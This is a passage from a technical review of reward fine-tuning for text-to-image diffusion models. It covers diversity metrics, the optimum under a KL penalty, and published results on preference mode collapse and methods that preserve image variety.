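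The result also depends on which pairs of images are averaged. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) measure LPIPS both within each prompt and across all images. The within-prompt average detects a fox that keeps reappearing, but it can miss a single style that the generator applies to every prompt if the compositions vary. The average across all images can miss repetition within a prompt. With 40 prompts and the same number of images for each, only about one pair in 40 comes from the same prompt, so this average would barely fall even if the images within every prompt became identical.

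An average can't show how the differences are distributed, either. Suppose a set of ten images contains five copies of one image and five copies of another, and the distance between the two images is 0.9. The average pairwise distance is 0.5, the same as for ten images that all differ from one another by 0.5.

Other measures compare the trained generator's images with the base model's. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the mean and spread of the two sets' features, and recall measures how much of the base model's range the trained generator still covers. Both also penalize changes the developer wanted, such as better lighting. Jena and colleagues therefore propose a spectral distance that compares only the spread,

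$$\sum_i \bigl(\lambda_i^{\text{trained}} - \lambda_i^{\text{base}}\bigr)^2$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the features along their principal directions. This measure misses a uniform drift in style. If training turned every picture into anime but left the features as spread out as before, the spectral distance would be zero.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty changes the outcome of training, because it makes moving away from the base model's mixture of images costly. For one prompt, let $p_0(x)$ be the base model's probability of image $x$ and $p(x)$ the trained generator's. Training maximizes

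$$\sum_x p(x)R(x) - \beta \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this by adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to $p(x)$ to zero:

$$R(x) - \beta\left(\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\log p(x)$ gives $\log p_0(x) + R(x)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every image. Exponentiating and normalizing then gives

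$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}}{\sum_{x'} p_0(x')\,e^{R(x')/\beta}}$$

The formula for two images in He and colleagues' paper on GARDO is the ratio of two such probabilities.

Suppose the base model draws the fox equally often in four styles, and a preference scorer's score depends only on the style. With $\beta = 0.05$, a style that scores 0.1 lower than another ends up with a share smaller by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. A checklist that all four styles pass gives them equal rewards, so each style keeps its one-quarter share.

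| Style | Preference score | Share, β = 0.5 | Share, β = 0.05 | Share with checklist, any β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1.0 | 32.9% | 86.5% | 25% |
| Oil painting | 0.9 | 27.0% | 11.7% | 25% |
| Watercolour | 0.8 | 22.1% | 1.6% | 25% |
| Pencil sketch | 0.7 | 18.1% | 0.2% | 25% |

Before training, two randomly chosen fox images have the same style 25% of the time. After training on the preference score with $\beta = 0.05$, this rises to 76%. The checklist preserves the base model's mix of styles but doesn't improve it. If 90% of the base model's images were photographs, 90% would still be photographs after training on the checklist.

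### When the ties break

Equal rewards are plausible when a judge answers only yes or no, as in Feng and colleagues' checklist. Many rewards instead use the judge's probability of "yes", which seldom produces exact ties. If the four styles received rewards of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93, their shares with $\beta = 0.05$ would be about 41%, 28%, 19% and 12%. This skew is much milder than the preference score's, but photographs again get the largest share.

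A threshold can restore the ties. *T-DIG* (2026), a method for increasing variety, penalizes an image only if its score for matching the prompt falls below a set level, so small differences in the judge's confidence above that level don't affect this penalty.

A checklist can also favour a style through its questions. If watercolours always fail one of ten questions, perhaps because the judge can't recognize a loosely painted sofa, their reward is 0.9 and their share falls from 25% to about 4%. If only half of them fail, the share still falls to about 16%, so a style also becomes rarer when the generator makes more mistakes in it. A question about dramatic lighting, like the most heavily weighted rule that *AutoRubric-T2I* learned, could make pencil sketches rarer in the same way.

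Adding a preference score to the checklist also breaks the ties. If all four styles pass every question, their shares are the same as with the preference score alone. With Ban and colleagues' combined reward, images did drift toward photorealism.

The formula also assumes that the penalty measures distance from the original base model. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that DiffusionNFT targets an optimum of the same form, but relative to an older copy of the generator. The effect can accumulate as this copy is repeatedly updated. If each round reached its optimum with $\beta = 0.5$, the table's third column would give the shares after one round and the fourth column the shares after ten. Exact ties would stay at 25% in every round, while the effect of a slight bias in the judge would grow with each one.

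### Diversity under a single score

To test how well a penalty works in practice, Jena and colleagues used backpropagation to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL on PickScore and HPSv2, with penalty strengths from 0.1 to 50. SDXL produced good images at a strength of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1. Training at each setting took 32 GPU-hours, so finding the right strength for a new generator takes a lot of compute.

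Scaling back the learned weights after training avoids this drawback. Jena and colleagues found that it did well on FID but gave lower recall and a larger spectral distance than their own method, especially with SDXL. Their method uses the base model's predictions in the early denoising steps, which mostly determine the kind of image, and gradually switches to the trained generator's predictions for the details. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people judged its images more varied and higher in quality than those of the trained generator alone. The method should also work with a checklist-trained generator, since it doesn't depend on the reward.

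Lee and colleagues instead changed the training with DAV, a method that alternates between searching for varied images with high rewards and training the generator to imitate them. Imitation penalizes the generator for leaving out any kind of image in the search results, while ordinary reward training lets it settle on one kind. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the LAION aesthetic score as the reward, using 40 animal prompts and three random seeds.

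| Method | Aesthetic score | LPIPS across all images | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Clark and colleagues' method | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

DAV reached the highest aesthetic score and kept more variety than the three older methods, but it still lost some variety. Its ImageReward score ended slightly above the base model's, so a developer who checked only that held-out score would have missed the loss. Few of the image pairs share a prompt, so the drop in LPIPS probably means that pictures of different animals came to look more alike.

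TDPO, Zhang and colleagues' 2024 method, gave more varied pictures than DDPO in their own comparison, but Lee and colleagues' results don't confirm that advantage. TDPO had the lowest LPIPS in the table at almost the same aesthetic score as DDPO. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TDPO, because the DDPO figures come from the last checkpoint before overoptimization and TDPO's come from a fixed point in training. TDPO's LPIPS also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

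### Adding a second scorer

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, compare diversity under one scorer and under two. They use "preference mode collapse" for a generator's convergence on a narrow range of images that score well, and they built a benchmark for it, DivGenBench. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four measures:

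- **Faces:** the average similarity between the faces in portraits, where lower means more varied.
- **Style:** how much of a large collection of real paintings the generated ones resemble, relative to a reference set of real paintings.
- **Layout:** how little the positions of objects overlap between images for the same prompt.
- **Tone:** how widely saturation, brightness and contrast vary between images.

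Most of the prompts specify the variation, for example by naming an art style or a person's age. The face, style and tone measures therefore mostly test whether the generator can still produce different images on request. The layout measure comes closest to testing whether the generator varies its images without instructions.

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with several methods, using either HPSv2.1 alone or HPSv2.1 plus CLIP's text-matching score.

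| Method | Reward | Faces (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
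| SRPO | HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |
| D²-Align | HPSv2.1 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| D²-Align | HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |

With Flow-GRPO, training on HPSv2.1 alone did severe damage, and adding CLIP improved all four measures. With DanceGRPO, adding CLIP improved three of them. This is some evidence that a second scorer protects variety, but CLIP directly rewards following the prompt, which is most of what DivGenBench tests. Part of the benefit may also come from weaker optimization of HPSv2.1, since its score rose less in the generators trained with two scorers. Under Flow-GRPO, for instance, it rose from 0.310 to 0.367 with one scorer and to 0.343 with two.

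The methods that correct HPSv2.1's biases did better than adding CLIP to an uncorrected score. SRPO, Shen and colleagues' method, subtracts the score for an unwanted prompt. With HPSv2.1 alone, it beat the base model on three measures, and adding CLIP worsened all three. D²-Align, Chen and colleagues' own method, learns a correction to the scorer's prompt vector before training the generator, and it beat the base model on all four measures with or without CLIP. However, SRPO and D²-Align trained the generator for only 20 steps, versus 300 for the other two methods, and the methods optimize differently.

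People also noticed the collapse. In a study with 20 evaluators and 80 sets of images, they chose the base model for tonal variety 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3%, Flow-GRPO 7.7% and D²-Align 33.7%.

None of these experiments trained a generator on a checklist, so the equal shares in the fox example are still a prediction. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, style scores fell under HPSv3 and rose under a learned rubric, which is encouraging. But these scores measure whether images have the requested style, so a generator could score well by drawing the same watercolour fox every time someone asks for one.

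### Rewarding a set of images

A reward can detect repetition if it compares images with one another. *DiverseGRPO* groups a prompt's images by their DreamSim distances and adds a bonus for images in small groups:

$$R_i = Q_i + 0.7\sqrt{\frac{N}{n_k}}$$

Here $Q_i$ is the preference score, $N$ is the number of images for the prompt and $n_k$ is the number in image $i$'s group. The method also restrains the early denoising steps more strongly. According to the paper, the first third of the steps accounts for about two thirds of the diversity, but an ordinary KL penalty is weakest there because it divides by the noise variance.

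With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the full method raised the DreamSim distance from 0.128 to 0.152 under PickScore and from 0.163 to 0.185 under HPSv3, with slightly higher quality scores in both cases. The baseline was Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much diversity an ordinary penalty would have preserved.

The printed formula could also reward bad images for being unusual. If 15 of 16 images are alike, the remaining one gets a bonus about 2.1 higher than the others. The paper's average PickScores all lie between 0.84 and 0.89, so unless the code rescales the two parts of the reward, the bonus would outweigh any difference in quality. GARDO avoids this by applying its diversity bonus only to images with above-average rewards.

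*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) builds variety into a structured reward. It scores each image in a set on seven colours and counts the best score for each colour. Adding up these best scores would give 1 for four entirely red images and 4 for a red, a blue, a green and a yellow one. The method multiplies each colour score by PickScore to discourage ugly or oversaturated images. A developer who uses such a reward has to choose which kinds of variety to include, because seven colour scores would not stop the fox from always sleeping in the same pose.
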